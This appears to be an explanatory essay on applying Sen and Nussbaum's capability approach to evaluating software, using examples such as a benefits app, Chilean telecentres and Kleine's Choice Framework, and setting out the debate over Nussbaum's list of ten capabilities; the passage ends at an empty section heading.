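# Applying Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach to software: choosing, measuring and weighting capabilities

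## What the capability approach says

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people's lives are going, and how good a policy or institution is, by what people are really able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and many others have developed it since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), the framework rests on the claims that the freedom to achieve well-being has primary moral importance and that well-being consists in what people can do and be. Its users include philosophers of education and health, and the United Nations Development Programme, which publishes the Human Development Reports. People who design or evaluate software can also use it, by finding out what people can do and be with the software in their lives. This may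 differ a good deal from what the software's features or user ratings suggest.

### Equality of what?

Moral philosophers who favour equality must say what people should have equal amounts of. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) examined the two main candidates of the time. One was utility, meaning pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. The other was what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which he presumed every rational person wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Sen tested both against the case of a disabled person who has the same income as everyone else.

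Utilitarians want the largest possible sum of utility. Suppose a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a second person, whom Sen calls a pleasure-wizard. A utilitarian dividing a fixed sum between them must give more to the pleasure-wizard, because each extra unit produces more utility there. The disabled person ends up with less income and also gets less utility from it. Sen acknowledged that a utilitarian would give the disabled person more if, at the point of equal division, extra money added more to their utility. His objection is that nothing in the theory guarantees this.

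One repair is to equalise each person's total utility instead of maximising the sum. The disabled person's total is low, so they now get more income, but so do people whom only champagne and caviar can satisfy, which is a difficulty for this view. Sen then supposes that the disabled person is as contented as anybody because they have a jolly disposition, low aspirations, or a firm belief in reward after death. They lose their claim to more income, which rested entirely on low utility, even though they still cannot get about.

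Counting primary goods does no better, because it treats two people with the same income as equally well placed even if one is disabled. Rawls defended leaving such cases aside, arguing that they arouse pity and distract our moral perception. Sen replied that leaving them out may guarantee the opposite mistake, and that the problem extends well beyond disability because people's needs also vary with health, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and body size. He called focusing only on goods a kind of "fetishism", since advantage is a relation between persons and goods.

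Sen argued that the goods and the utility figures both leave out whether a person can do certain basic things: move about, meet their nutritional needs, be clothed and sheltered, and take part in the social life of the community. He offered this as a partial guide to equality. He admitted that ranking different combinations of these abilities would be a serious problem, and that any ranking would depend on the society.

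The case against measuring advantage by resources has been criticized. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later philosophers found the comparison with Rawls more complicated than Sen first made it, because primary goods are part of a theory of political justice and were never a general measure of well-being. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, notes that economists of the "basic needs" school, whom others had also criticized for focusing on goods, already treated goods as means to a minimally decent life and often measured life expectancy directly. These criticisms leave a narrower but still useful claim that equal resources are good evidence of equal advantage only among people who can get the same out of them.

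National figures also show that average income can be a poor guide to how long people live. In *The Concept of Development*, Sen (1988) compared income and life expectancy in 1984. South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. As Sen says, some of that gap comes from South Africa's very unequal distribution of income, so the comparison is not a clean measure of what people get out of a given income.

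The resources a person needs also depend on what other people have. Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, discusses Adam Smith's remark that custom had made leather shoes a necessity in eighteenth-century England, where even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without them. Appearing in public without shame is the same achievement anywhere, but it takes more goods in a richer society. A smartphone may now be a necessity in the same way, at least where schools and employers send all their notices to one.

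### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, gave a social version of the case of the jolly disabled person. People who have been poor, exploited or ill for a long time often limit their desires to what seems feasible, and may lack the courage to want more. Fulfilling those small desires doesn't show that they are doing well. Economists and philosophers call the result of this adjustment an adaptive preference, meaning a wish or level of satisfaction that has shrunk to fit poor circumstances.

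Saith uses Sen's labels to separate two faults in relying on reported happiness. "Physical condition neglect" means that a person can report being content while hungry or ill. "Valuation neglect" means that the report leaves out what the person thinks worth having. Someone may have learnt to be happy without a more comfortable life and still value one. This second fault is relevant to the common complaint that looking past a person's reported happiness is paternalistic. Sen answers that paternalism means overriding a person's own considered valuation, which is different from their happiness.

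Satisfaction is still informative. Sen counts happiness as one valuable thing among others, and treats desires as evidence of what people value. People's choices are also evidence, though weaker than economists have often supposed, because people choose out of duty or loyalty as well as for their own benefit. A high satisfaction score for software is doubtful if its users have never had anything better, and heavy use does not establish that they benefit from it.

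### The vocabulary, with a bicycle

A resource is a good, service or piece of information that a person can use as a means, such as a bicycle. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as getting to work quickly. *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both use the bicycle to illustrate the distinction. Working out how far a person can travel on a bicycle requires knowing much more than that they own one.

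Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how much a person can get out of a resource, such as a bicycle. Personal factors belong to the individual, such as physical condition or whether they have been taught to ride. Social factors come from norms, policies and power, such as whether the community lets women cycle. Environmental factors come from the physical and built surroundings, such as decent roads or bike paths. A failure in any of the three can prevent someone who owns a working bicycle from using it.

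Sen also distinguishes the characteristics of goods from functionings, which are features of persons. A bicycle has the characteristic of providing transport, whoever owns it. A program's feature list is a list of characteristics in this sense, and it contains no information about any particular user.

A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning if they choose to. A woman who may legally cycle, but whose neighbours would attack her for it, does not have the capability to cycle, because formal permission is not enough. Capabilities depend on external conditions, such as roads and neighbours, as much as on personal skills, such as balance. Sen applies the term only to people, although in computing it usually means what a machine can do.

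All the combinations of functionings open to a person, from which they can choose one, make up their capability set. The combinations need attention because things that are possible separately may be impossible together. Saith imagines someone who owns a sack of rice and a bicycle. If they cycle, they burn energy and end up moderately nourished. If they stay put, they are well nourished. The set therefore has two members:

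{(moderately nourished, transported), (well nourished, stationary)}

A person may be able to be well nourished or to get around, but not both. A checklist that listed each capability separately would not show this conflict.

Sen uses the example of two equally undernourished people to show why recording what people do is not enough. One is starving because she is poor, while the other is fasting for religious reasons and could eat. An evaluator who knew only their nutritional functioning would treat them alike, despite the difference in what each could have done. One way to capture this difference is to consider the capability set alongside the functioning. Basu and López-Calva hold that an evaluator needs at least the set of combinations a person could choose from and the one they chose. Sen's other way is to describe the functioning more fully, as a "refined functioning", so that fasting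 means going without food when one has the option of eating.

In practice, functionings are nearly always easier to observe than capabilities, and evaluators often settle for measuring them. This is defensible in some cases, such as with infants or people with advanced dementia, for whom being fed matters more than being able to choose to be fed.

### Sen's notation

Sen, in *Commodities and Capabilities*, a short book of 1985, put these relations into symbols. In simple form, x stands for the resources a person has, f for a way of using them, and b for the functionings that result:

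b = f(x)

Here b is a list with one entry for each functioning. Sen's own version, which Basu and López-Calva set out step by step, has an extra stage in which a function c turns goods into their characteristics, giving b = f(c(x)). Since c does not vary from person to person, it does no harm to fold it into f. The person picks f from a set F of the ways of using things that are feasible for them, and the conversion factors determine what F contains. They may also have a choice among several bundles of resources, X. The capability set, Q, is every b they could reach:

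Q = {b : b = f(x) for some f in F and some x in X}

Take two people, Mara and Joel, who own the same phone with the same data plan and have no other resources to choose from. Mara reads well and Joel cannot read. Count two functionings: keeping in touch with relatives, and managing one's own benefit claim, which the authorities handle through a written form in an app. Write 1 if the person achieves the functioning and 0 if not, in that order. Mara can use the phone for both purposes, for either, or for neither:

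Q(Mara) = {(1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0)}

Joel can make voice calls but cannot fill in the form:

Q(Joel) = {(1,0), (0,0)}

So Mara and Joel have the same x but different Q. Suppose Mara decides not to make a claim this month and only rings her relatives, and Joel rings his. Both have b = (1,0), and their phones' usage logs would look alike, although Mara could have had (1,1) and Joel could not. The fasting case has the same structure. A satisfaction survey might not show the difference either, if Joel stopped expecting to handle his own paperwork years ago.

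The symbols also help to identify what a remedy would change. A reading course enlarges F, the ways in which Joel can use his phone, while a version of the form that accepts spoken answers changes x. Either could make (1,1) achievable for him if there is no other obstacle, such as a voice service that does not cover his language. If a cousin filled in the form, the claim would be filed, but whether that counts as Joel managing his own claim depends on how the evaluator has defined that functioning.

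The notation, which researchers have since extended to AI systems, lacks two things. The first is a measure of how good a capability set is. Parikh's (2025) preliminary formal model, *A Model for the Capability Approach*, scores a person's position by the best outcome they could reach. Under that rule, options a person would never take add nothing. Sen disagrees. If someone chooses life A from among A, B, C and D, and the other three then become unavailable, he thinks it is reasonable to say they have lost something even though they still have A. The second is a way to show how people's choices affect each other's options. Each person's Q treats everyone else's choices as given, yet two parents of an infant may each be able to take a demanding job only if the other does not. Parikh adds that new capabilities can do harm, as when someone learns to pick locks.

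### From a framework to an evaluation

Sen deliberately left the framework without a fixed list of capabilities, a set of weights or a rule for distributing capabilities, so different users can fill it in for different ends. Nussbaum's version is a partial theory of justice. It names ten central capabilities and requires every government to secure a threshold level of each for every citizen. Anyone below a threshold counts as wronged. The theory is partial because it does not settle what justice requires once everyone is above the thresholds. Nussbaum first based it on Aristotle's account of human flourishing, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. Sen objects to any list that theorists fix in advance without public discussion, so an evaluator can adopt the capability approach without adopting Nussbaum's ten.

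To operationalize an open framework, or turn it into a procedure somebody can carry out, an evaluator first needs a list of the capabilities that will count. As Sen points out, what people do and are can be subdivided without end, so drawing up the list is already a value judgement. For example, being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid is a capability, but few evaluations would have reason to include it.

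The evaluator then needs indicators, which are observable quantities that stand for the capabilities or functionings on the list. A plausible indicator can be badly misleading. Sen describes two poor people, the richer of whom buys and eats more food but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. An evaluator who used food purchases as the indicator would wrongly conclude that the richer person was better nourished.

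The last step is to choose a rule for combining the indicators, or to give a reason not to combine them. An option that is at least as good as another on every item and better on at least one ranks higher by dominance, without any need for weights. Where one option is better on some items and worse on others, the evaluator can assign weights, and Sen suggests that wide ranges will often be enough where exact numbers would be falsely precise. The evaluator can also leave the figures separate, as Sen did when he compared China and India in the early 1980s. The World Bank's national product figures were of little help because projecting them backwards made India much richer than China in 1960, which no account from the period supports. Sen learned more from separate indicators. Life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and literacy was over two-thirds in China and about one-third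 in India, but China had also had a major famine in 1959–61 and had poorer access to news.

Someone comparing two countries can stop there, but a town with money for either a swimming pool or a bus line to the next city (Parikh's example) has to pick one. The people who would swim may not be the people who need the bus.

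## Deciding what is being judged: the software, the people and the comparison

Joel cannot use the app for claiming his benefits. An evaluator of that app could be judging the form on his screen, the office's decision to take claims through an app, or the whole process that people like Joel must go through to get their money. Each needs different evidence, so before listing capabilities, the evaluator has to settle what part the software plays in people's lives, what the evaluation is for, whose lives count, and what to compare them with.

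### The part the software plays

Haenssgen and Ariana (2017) say in *The place of technology in the Capability Approach* that most capability theorists, including Sen, treat technology as a resource. Johnstone, who proposed the approach to computer ethicists in 2007, also treated it as a resource, describing technologies as tools for "cognitive functionings" such as calculation and communication. Haenssgen and Ariana object that this does not set technology apart, since people also need food to think well. An evaluator who treats software as a resource studies users one by one and records what each can do with it, given their eyesight, reading ability, connection and so on.

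Small details of a design can then matter a great deal. In *Design for Development* (2009), the philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken draws this lesson from the history of the bicycle and complains that designers concentrate too much on usability and user satisfaction. In her doctoral thesis, *Taking a Capability Approach to Technology and Its Design* (2013), she recommends moving back and forth between "zooming in" on the design and "zooming out" to the social and technical network around it. A designer who had worked on lamps for poor communities told her that the ultimate purpose of the lamps was to let people walk to an outdoor toilet at night without fear, or do their homework after a day spent looking after the family's cattle.

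An evaluator who examines the benefits app closely might find that the form times out too quickly for slow readers. If they also examine the system around it, they might find that the office has too few staff to process the claims. In that case, fixing the form would still leave people waiting for their money.

Oosterlaken also distinguishes calling a product inappropriate for disabled users, which is a claim about how well it fits them, from calling it unjust, which requires a further moral principle. The two judgements are easily confused. People make the second about a building that wheelchair users cannot enter, for example, and she thinks the capability approach can supply the principle it needs.

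Haenssgen and Ariana argue that technical objects serve as resources and also change what people can get out of other resources. They call the first dimension "generative". Any object has it, because its own characteristics can be useful to somebody. Even a broken machine may be useful in this way. An anthropologist reported that Sri Lankan fishermen with no electricity bought television sets, which arguably helped them identify with a group they wanted to belong to. The second dimension is "transformative". A stove changes what people can get out of food, and a phone changes what they can get out of a doctor who lives some distance away. In that role, the phone works like a conversion factor.

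Haenssgen and Ariana argue that objects get this second dimension from their surroundings. They therefore add a technological class of conversion factors to the personal, social and environmental ones. It includes network coverage, local know-how and the other tools people have for the same job. Know-how can be misapplied. For example, farmers in Punjab who were used to bullocks put blankets over their tractors in winter, which risked overheating the engines.

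To try out the scheme, Haenssgen and Ariana held interviews and group discussions about phones and health care with 89 villagers in rural Rajasthan, India, and 89 in rural Gansu, China. The capability they considered was receiving dignified and trustworthy care during illness. One man in Gansu would ring the village doctor, describe his symptoms and then ask the doctor to come. Villagers who lived close to a doctor saw no need to ring. A 60-year-old woman in Rajasthan could answer her phone and hang up but did not know how to make a call, so she could not ring a doctor. People from a village without a signal borrowed phones in the next village, often to call an ambulance or a birth attendant. Phones could also change the care itself. One private doctor had begun telling callers to come to his clinic because he had too often arrived at a house and found a different disease from the one he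 expected.

For software in this role, the quantity to measure is the change in what people can get from the doctor, the job centre or the bus service. Phone ownership and the number of calls would be poor indicators of that change. Haenssgen and Ariana hypothesise that phones do least for the people most cut off from care, but interviews of this kind cannot show how common the pattern is.

It is less clear whether technology needs a class of its own. Haenssgen and Ariana themselves discuss the anthropologist Miller's view that objects of every kind, including roads and gardens, teach people how to behave. A missing phone signal could also be classed as an environmental factor, like a missing road. The separate class is probably most useful as a reminder to look for technological factors.

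Software can also affect people who have never opened it, when it is part of the institutions they live under. Johnstone later made this point about technology in general, with the example of refrigerated transport, which lets people eat a varied diet all year without operating it. Zheng and Stahl went further in 2011, arguing that technology develops together with people's values and their ways of choosing. Oosterlaken's example is the peer pressure to join a social network, which can change what people think belonging requires. If this is right, the evaluator's work is harder, because a system may have partly shaped the values of people who have used it for years. Haenssgen and Ariana object that other resources may shape values too.

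Zheng and Stahl drew on critical theory, a tradition of social criticism concerned with domination, because they found Sen reluctant to address power. *Critical Agency and Development* (2024) makes the same criticism. In *The ideology behind the technology*, the geographer Dorothea Kleine (2009) agrees that Sen is not very explicit about social constraints, but sees them as implicit in his distinction between functionings and capabilities. That seems fair, but an evaluator could describe Joel's capability set completely without finding out who decided that claims must be in writing. When software is part of an institution, the evaluation should cover everyone the institution's rules affect and record who sets those rules.

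### What the evaluation is for

A council deciding whether to renew its contract for the benefits app needs to know how the app has affected people's options, while the team building the next version needs to know which obstacles it could remove. In *How the Capability Approach can help Designing for Values*, a booklet from Delft University of Technology, Kimhur and Janssen (2025) sort such purposes into four uses of the approach and accept that a project may combine them.

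They call the first use "evaluation": identifying problems and assessing the effects of a design. Janssen studied a housing block with a new inner garden. The residents felt safer and closer to one another, but the garden's closed gate shut out people living just outside the block, who already felt strongly displaced because of the area's history. Many planning tools treat shared spaces as a sign of a neighbourhood's social quality, and by that measure the garden was simply an improvement.

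"Solutions" means working out what a design has to do. In Seoul, a project team found that migrants entitled to social housing were missing out on it because they lacked information. Kimhur set the requirements for a booklet in everyday words, which also explained things Koreans take for granted. "Process" means asking the same questions about the design work itself. For example, disabled residents cannot influence a town's cycling plan if they cannot get into the room where people discuss it. "Agenda" means using the vocabulary to give researchers from different fields a common problem, such as removing whatever stops people from cycling.

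Oosterlaken instead distinguishes between a narrow and a broad use of the approach in design. In the narrow use, which she calls capability sensitive design, designers aim to expand people's capabilities. In the broad use, they also adopt the approach's concern with participation, agency and justice. A team could achieve the narrow aim but not the broad one, for instance by building an app that expands people's capabilities without ever consulting them.

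These lists rest on a distinction that Kimhur and Janssen take from the capability scholar Sabina Alkire. Evaluative analysis establishes what capabilities people have, and prospective analysis explores how to expand them. Prospective analysis needs more assumptions. *Towards Applications of Capability Sensitive Design of Technologies* (Slavova, Venter and Baduza, 2013) describes it as being about causes and probabilities. For example, it is an evaluative finding that Joel cannot manage his claim, but the prediction that spoken answers would let him do so is a causal claim that could turn out to be false.

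Kimhur and Janssen acknowledge that designers usually cannot observe expanded capabilities, because these lie in the future, though an accurate virtual simulation may sometimes help. Work with the concept in design therefore often remains "more conceptual than empirical". They advise designers to go ahead without resolving this first. That is reasonable for a team looking for ideas, but the team's forecast is not evidence that anyone has gained a capability, so someone has to check after the release.

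### Tracing the links with the Choice Framework

Kleine developed the Choice Framework for this kind of checking while studying how Chile's internet policies affected very small businesses, and presented it in *ICT4What?* (2010). Funders of technology projects tend to decide on the intended effects in advance and then look for those. Kleine thought this was a bad way to study something as versatile as the internet, so she starts from an outcome a person values and works backwards to find what made it possible.

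Her main example is a woman in her fifties who ran a carpentry business with her husband and had a household income of about $440 a month. As a young woman she had a pen friend in Kaiserslautern, Germany, whom she had never been able to visit. During the 2006 football World Cup, she went to a telecentre, a free public internet room, in her local library, followed links from the tournament's website and took a virtual tour of the town.

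Kleine begins with the outcome. The primary outcome is always choice, and here the woman had gained an option. The secondary outcome is whatever the person wanted, which for her was to see more of the world. On a standard questionnaire, her visit might well have counted as "personal usage" or "other". Kleine admits that she mostly records achieved functionings as a stand-in for capabilities, and that she will miss some capabilities.

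Four dimensions of choice come next: whether an option exists, whether the person is aware of it, whether they take it, and whether they get what they chose. Kleine added awareness, which she calls "sense of choice", after seeing that people in Chile knew they could use the internet for email and chat but not for calls, because their training and the media had stressed other uses. An evaluator who asked only whether the telecentre's computers could make calls would have missed this lack of awareness.

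Kleine suggests that even a real trip to Germany could count as a capability for the woman, because it was feasible. This is generous, because she had spent her savings on her children's education. Her capability set may have included the trip or the education, but not both. The virtual tour cost her no money, but it took some of her time.

The third element is agency, which Kleine bases on ten kinds of resource: material, financial, natural, geographical, educational, psychological, cultural and social resources, health, and information. She later added time. She uses "resource" more broadly than usual, since good health and self-confidence are normally classed as personal conversion factors. The woman had no computer, but friends had told her that the telecentre was free, she could walk there, and she knew the librarian. She could read, knew a little English, and was not shy about asking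 for help.

The last element is structure, meaning the laws, policies, norms and public debate around the person, the availability and cost of the technology, and the skills it requires. The Chilean state had put telecentres in libraries, with hardware worth $9.2 million from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. It also offered free computer courses, and the woman took one. The telecentre limited people to half an hour at busy times. Custom also limited her to times when nobody expected her to be cooking or serving customers.

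This chain could easily have broken. If the telecentre had opened only around lunchtime, the same computers might have been useless to her. But the framework gives no estimate of how much each link mattered, and this is one case, chosen for illustration from a study of 29 business owners. Kleine herself says that the framework's breadth limits its depth, and that it suits individuals better than groups.

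In *A Decade of Applying the Capability Approach via the Choice Framework* (2019), Kleine reports that some practitioners found the framework too complex and some scholars found it too simple. For workshops in South Africa, she cut it down to four steps. Participants named the outcomes they wanted, then what would help or hinder them, then the resources they could access, and then what was achievable and who could make it happen. This took 90 minutes to two hours. Kleine found the first step much easier while a project was still being designed. Afterwards, it could reveal that local people had wanted something else.

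### Who counts

Kleine's fieldwork shows the risk of starting from a satisfied user. In the small town she calls Algun, another government system, the public purchasing website Chilecompra, was taking options away. From June 2005, local authorities had to put any purchase above about £90 out to tender on the site and could not award the contract to anyone outside it.

Kleine followed twelve carpenters in Algun who were hoping for a large public order, perhaps for school furniture. Ten had taken free computer courses. By March 2006 only three were registered with Chilecompra, and they were getting more emails from it than they could handle. They expected to miss any furniture tender, and would not have known how to bid if they had seen one. The winning prices they saw on the site barely covered the cost of materials. Meanwhile, the telecentre was reaching many of the people it was meant for.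 Of the 55 visitors on the day Kleine surveyed it, 22 were women, and some were day labourers or unemployed.

A survey of Chilecompra's registered suppliers would have reached three of the twelve carpenters. The other nine were affected non-users, people who do not use a system but whose options depend on it. Other people in the town were affected too. Slavova and colleagues point out that the system's emphasis on price also narrowed the choices of the buying officials, who could not give weight to local jobs or the environment even if the residents whose taxes they were spending would have wanted them to.

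Some affected people do not know that the system exists. Suppose a letting agency uses software to rank people who apply for flats. The software is a resource for the agent, but for an applicant it is part of the institution that decides where they can live. Applicants have no accounts, so the usage logs list only agents, and nobody asks applicants to rate the software. An evaluator would have to find them through the agency's records of refusals or by recruiting people who are looking for a flat. Even then, the applicants may not know why they were refused, so the evaluator would have to both interview them and examine how the software ranks people.

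Kleine's idea of "directional control" gives some guidance on how much to involve people. A telecentre leaves people free to decide what to do with it, while a purchasing system like Chilecompra has a narrow purpose that somebody else chose. The narrower the purpose, the greater the risk that it differs from what people want, and the more Kleine would involve them in planning and evaluation. She focuses on a project's target group, but it seems at least as important to involve people who cannot avoid a system.

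### Compared with what

Suppose that before the benefits app existed, Joel could tell a clerk at a counter about his claim. Whether the app has harmed him depends on what we compare it with.

| The app compared with | Could Joel manage his claim that way? | Can he with the present app? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old counter | Yes | No | He has lost a capability |
| No app and no counter | No | No | The app makes no difference to him |
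| An app that accepts spoken answers | Yes | No | A different design would serve him better |

Comparing the app with the counter is the right way to judge the change as a whole, while comparing it with the spoken version is more useful to a designer. The middle row would suit a supplier who wanted to show that the app had done no harm. That comparison is fair only if the counter would have closed anyway. If the office closed the counter because of the app, the closure is one of the app's effects, and leaving it out would hide Joel's loss.

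Ideally, the evaluator collects a baseline before the software arrives. Kleine describes a study in Brazil in which the researcher Sammia Poveda gave people questionnaires at the beginning and end of two computer courses. One course taught particular programs, and the other started from problems the participants wanted to solve. Both groups gained in education and skills, but the second gained more in confidence, contacts and other psychological and social resources. Kleine warns against crediting the courses with all of the change. Comparing two courses helps because an outside event that affected both groups equally would not explain the difference between them, though a difference in who signed up might.

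Evaluators often arrive too late to record a clean baseline. Kleine visited Algun both before and after the purchasing rule took effect, but the region had already been a pilot area for Chilecompra, so even her first visit did not provide one. An evaluator who arrives after the change can ask people how they used to do things, or study a place that has kept the old arrangement. Memories are unreliable and towns differ, but either method is better than assuming that people had nothing before.

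A verdict on software can also go out of date quickly, because the supplier can change the product after the evaluation. The report should give the version and date, and name the features on which each finding depends. If Joel can manage his claim only because a new version accepts spoken answers, the finding no longer holds for him if a later release drops that feature, though it probably still holds if only the colour scheme changes. The alternatives to the app need checking as well. An office might keep its counter open for people who cannot use the app and then close it a year later, and Joel would lose the capability even though the app had not changed.

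## Who decides which capabilities count: Nussbaum's list and Sen's objection

An evaluator comparing the benefits app with the old counter must choose which capabilities to compare. Candidates include managing one's own claim, keeping one's income private from relatives, finding out why the office refused a claim, and talking with the clerk. Nussbaum and Sen disagree about who should make such choices. Nussbaum thinks a philosopher can justify one short list of capabilities that every government owes its citizens. Sen thinks the people concerned should settle the list through public discussion, and that it should vary with its purpose.

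### The case for a list

Nussbaum (2003) argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that nobody can use capabilities to judge whether a society is just without saying which ones are central. Sen often writes as if freedom in general were the goal, but freedoms conflict. The freedom of rich people to make large campaign donations makes other people's votes worth less, and the freedom of firms to pollute limits everyone else's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. Some freedoms are also trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, or bad, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race.

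Sen answered Nussbaum at a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001. He compared freedom to male strength, which is good in itself even though men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum was not satisfied, because some freedoms, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment, are unjust by definition rather than good things that can be misused.

Nussbaum also denies that the strength of people's wishes shows which freedoms are central. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to escape a helmet law, while many citizens would pay little to keep their vote. She still counts the vote as an entitlement and riding without a helmet as a matter of taste. The same point applies to a software team that ranks features by demand, since few people would pay in advance for a way to appeal against an automated refusal because few expect to need one.

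These arguments establish that an evaluator has to select, which Sen accepts. They do not yet establish that one selection will serve everywhere.

### The ten capabilities

Each item on Nussbaum's list is something a person should be able to do or be. In the 2003 version they are:

1. **Life:** living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health:** being healthy, including in reproduction, with enough food and adequate shelter.
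3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely, being safe from assault inside and outside the home, and having choice in sex and reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** using a mind that education has developed, enjoying and making works of one's own choice, and speaking and worshipping freely.
5. **Emotions:** loving, grieving, and feeling gratitude or justified anger, without fear stunting one's emotional growth.
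6. **Practical reason:** forming one's own idea of a good life and thinking critically about how to plan it.
7. **Affiliation:** living with other people and caring about them, and having the social conditions for self-respect, including protection from discrimination.
8. **Other species:** living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. **Play:** laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment:** taking an effective part in political decisions, and being able to hold property and look for work on equal terms with others.

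Nussbaum justifies the list by human dignity. She starts from the idea of a life worthy of a human being, drawn partly from Karl Marx's early writings, and argues that a life lacking even one of the ten capabilities would fall short of it. A society that does not secure all ten for every citizen, up to some threshold, is not fully just, however rich it is. The requirement applies to each person separately, so a family's prosperity does not make up for a daughter who cannot leave the house. Having plenty of one capability also does not make up for lacking another.

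She also relies on what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles for their own reasons. For example, the Amish believe it is wrong to take part in politics. They can still support everyone's right to vote, because under the list governments should provide the capability and individuals choose the functioning. Mandatory voting would violate their beliefs. Whether such a consensus exists across the world is an empirical question, and the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns doubts that it does, because it would need more tolerance than many real societies have.

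The items on Nussbaum's list are deliberately abstract, so that citizens, legislatures and courts can specify them locally. Nussbaum (2014), in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, says that nations should set their own thresholds and set them high. India made schooling an enforceable constitutional right in 2010, before its schools could provide it for everyone. Kerala and Tamil Nadu had already shown that the aim was achievable by coming close to enrolling every child in elementary school. The Supreme Court had also ordered schools throughout the country to serve a free midday meal, which gave parents a reason not to send their children out to work. The order included guidelines for calories and grams of protein, so the general capability of being educated had led to a standard that inspectors could measure.

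Thresholds also change over time. The elementary schooling that Adam Smith admired in Scotland would now leave a person shut out of most jobs.

Nussbaum treats the list as open to revision, and she has changed her mind about how far countries may differ in applying it. In 2003, she wrote that a right to free speech that suited Germany might be too restrictive for the United States. She was referring to Germany's ban on antisemitic speech, which she thought the country's history justified. Attempts to suppress books about Hinduism in India, including one by the scholar Wendy Doniger, later persuaded her that governments and campaigners will abuse any such exception. She now defends much the same high threshold for freedom of speech, religion and association in every nation, though she says anyone may argue the other side.

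### Sen's refusal of one fixed list

Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, compares a "fixed and final" list, meant to serve every purpose, to a mausoleum. Sen (2005) explains in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that leaving a capability off such a list gives it zero weight in every evaluation, regardless of the evaluation's purpose or the circumstances.

A fixed list of capabilities can leave out ones that become important as circumstances change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Since the arrival of the internet, Sen says, access to the web and the freedom to communicate have become important to all Indians. (Strictly, web access is a resource and communicating is the capability.)

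People also learn from discussion. Feminist economists, for instance, drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier writers had hardly recognised. Sen thinks a theorist who closes the list denies the public the chance to make more such discoveries.

Sen does not object to lists as such, and has used several, starting with the basic capabilities in his 1979 lecture. He and the economist Jean Drèze used one list of elementary capabilities to study hunger and another to study India's economic and social record. In 1989, the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him to help develop what became the United Nations' Human Development Index. They kept its list very short, partly because they had to calculate the index from available statistics. A lack of statistics is a sensible reason to leave a capability out of an index, but it does not justify deciding that nobody is entitled to that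 capability. Sen calls Nussbaum's list extremely useful for stating minimal rights against deprivation, as long as nobody takes it for the only list.

Sen and Nussbaum disagree less about which capabilities matter than their debate might suggest. In 1995, David Crocker compared Sen's scattered examples with Nussbaum's list and found twelve items in common, thirteen that only Nussbaum mentioned and one that only Sen did. David Clark later read more of Sen's work and found eight more items that only Sen mentioned. But in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, Crocker (2008) came to think such counts misleading, because Nussbaum prescribes her items to every government, while Sen offers his as illustrations of what people may have reason to value.

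### Is the list paternalistic or undemocratic?

Nussbaum's principles lead her to condemn the caste system and female genital mutilation even where the victims consent. In her early work, she also described a flourishing human life and said governments should promote it. Critics worried that governments would then decide how people should live.

Crocker describes three replies by Nussbaum. Individuals and communities can specify the general items in their own way. Governments promote capabilities, not functionings, so people remain free to live badly by the list's standards. And one of the ten capabilities is the ability to form one's own idea of a good life. These are good answers to the charge that the list forces anyone to live in a particular way, but weaker answers to the complaint that somebody else has chosen which options the state will support. A citizen with no interest in play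 or other species would still have to pay taxes to support them.

Crocker's own objection is that dignity doesn't help select the items on Nussbaum's list. He accepts that people have dignity because they can shape their own lives, but says Nussbaum never shows how this leads to play or bodily integrity in particular. He adds that the dignity of someone with advanced dementia hardly depends on their ability to control their environment. Nussbaum has a partial answer, since she rejects the view that dignity belongs only to the rational part of a person and explicitly extends it to babies and people with dementia. This helps explain who has dignity, but not why the list has ten items or why raising children isn't one of them.

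Robeyns made three objections to Nussbaum's list in articles from 2003 and 2005: different purposes need different lists, no single theorist can know enough about every society, and a list lacks political legitimacy if the people it affects had no part in making it. Nussbaum consulted widely, but the philosopher Alison Jaggar complained in 2006 that Nussbaum kept control over whose testimony counted. Nussbaum could accept a view that agreed with the list as sound and dismiss one that disagreed as an adaptive preference. A design team that interviews users and then interprets the results alone has the same control over whose views count.

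In *Making Capability Lists*, Claassen (2011) defends the philosopher's role. He thinks most philosophers who write lists act as citizens, offering them to other citizens who are free to reject them, while critics have in mind a philosopher-king who would impose a list because it is true. His view fits Nussbaum's separation of justification from implementation. She believes that good arguments support her list in every country, but would use it to persuade, and would reserve military and economic sanctions for crimes against humanity. Claassen accepts that different purposes need different lists, but says a philosopher can propose one for each. A philosopher can also study data and public debates first, although he notes that this may attract more political criticism.

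Claassen then argues that Sen's side needs a list too. A public discussion is fair only if people can take part as equals. They need information, some skill in reasoning and freedom from violence, and these are themselves capabilities or depend on them. So somebody has to select some capabilities before the discussion that is supposed to select them. This seems right, but the list it requires is short. Fair discussion depends on physical safety and basic education much more obviously than on play. Byskov (*Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, 2017) thinks that defenders of the philosophical side overestimate how much theory the selection needs, and that philosophers should work on strengthening democratic processes instead.

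### What Sen leaves open

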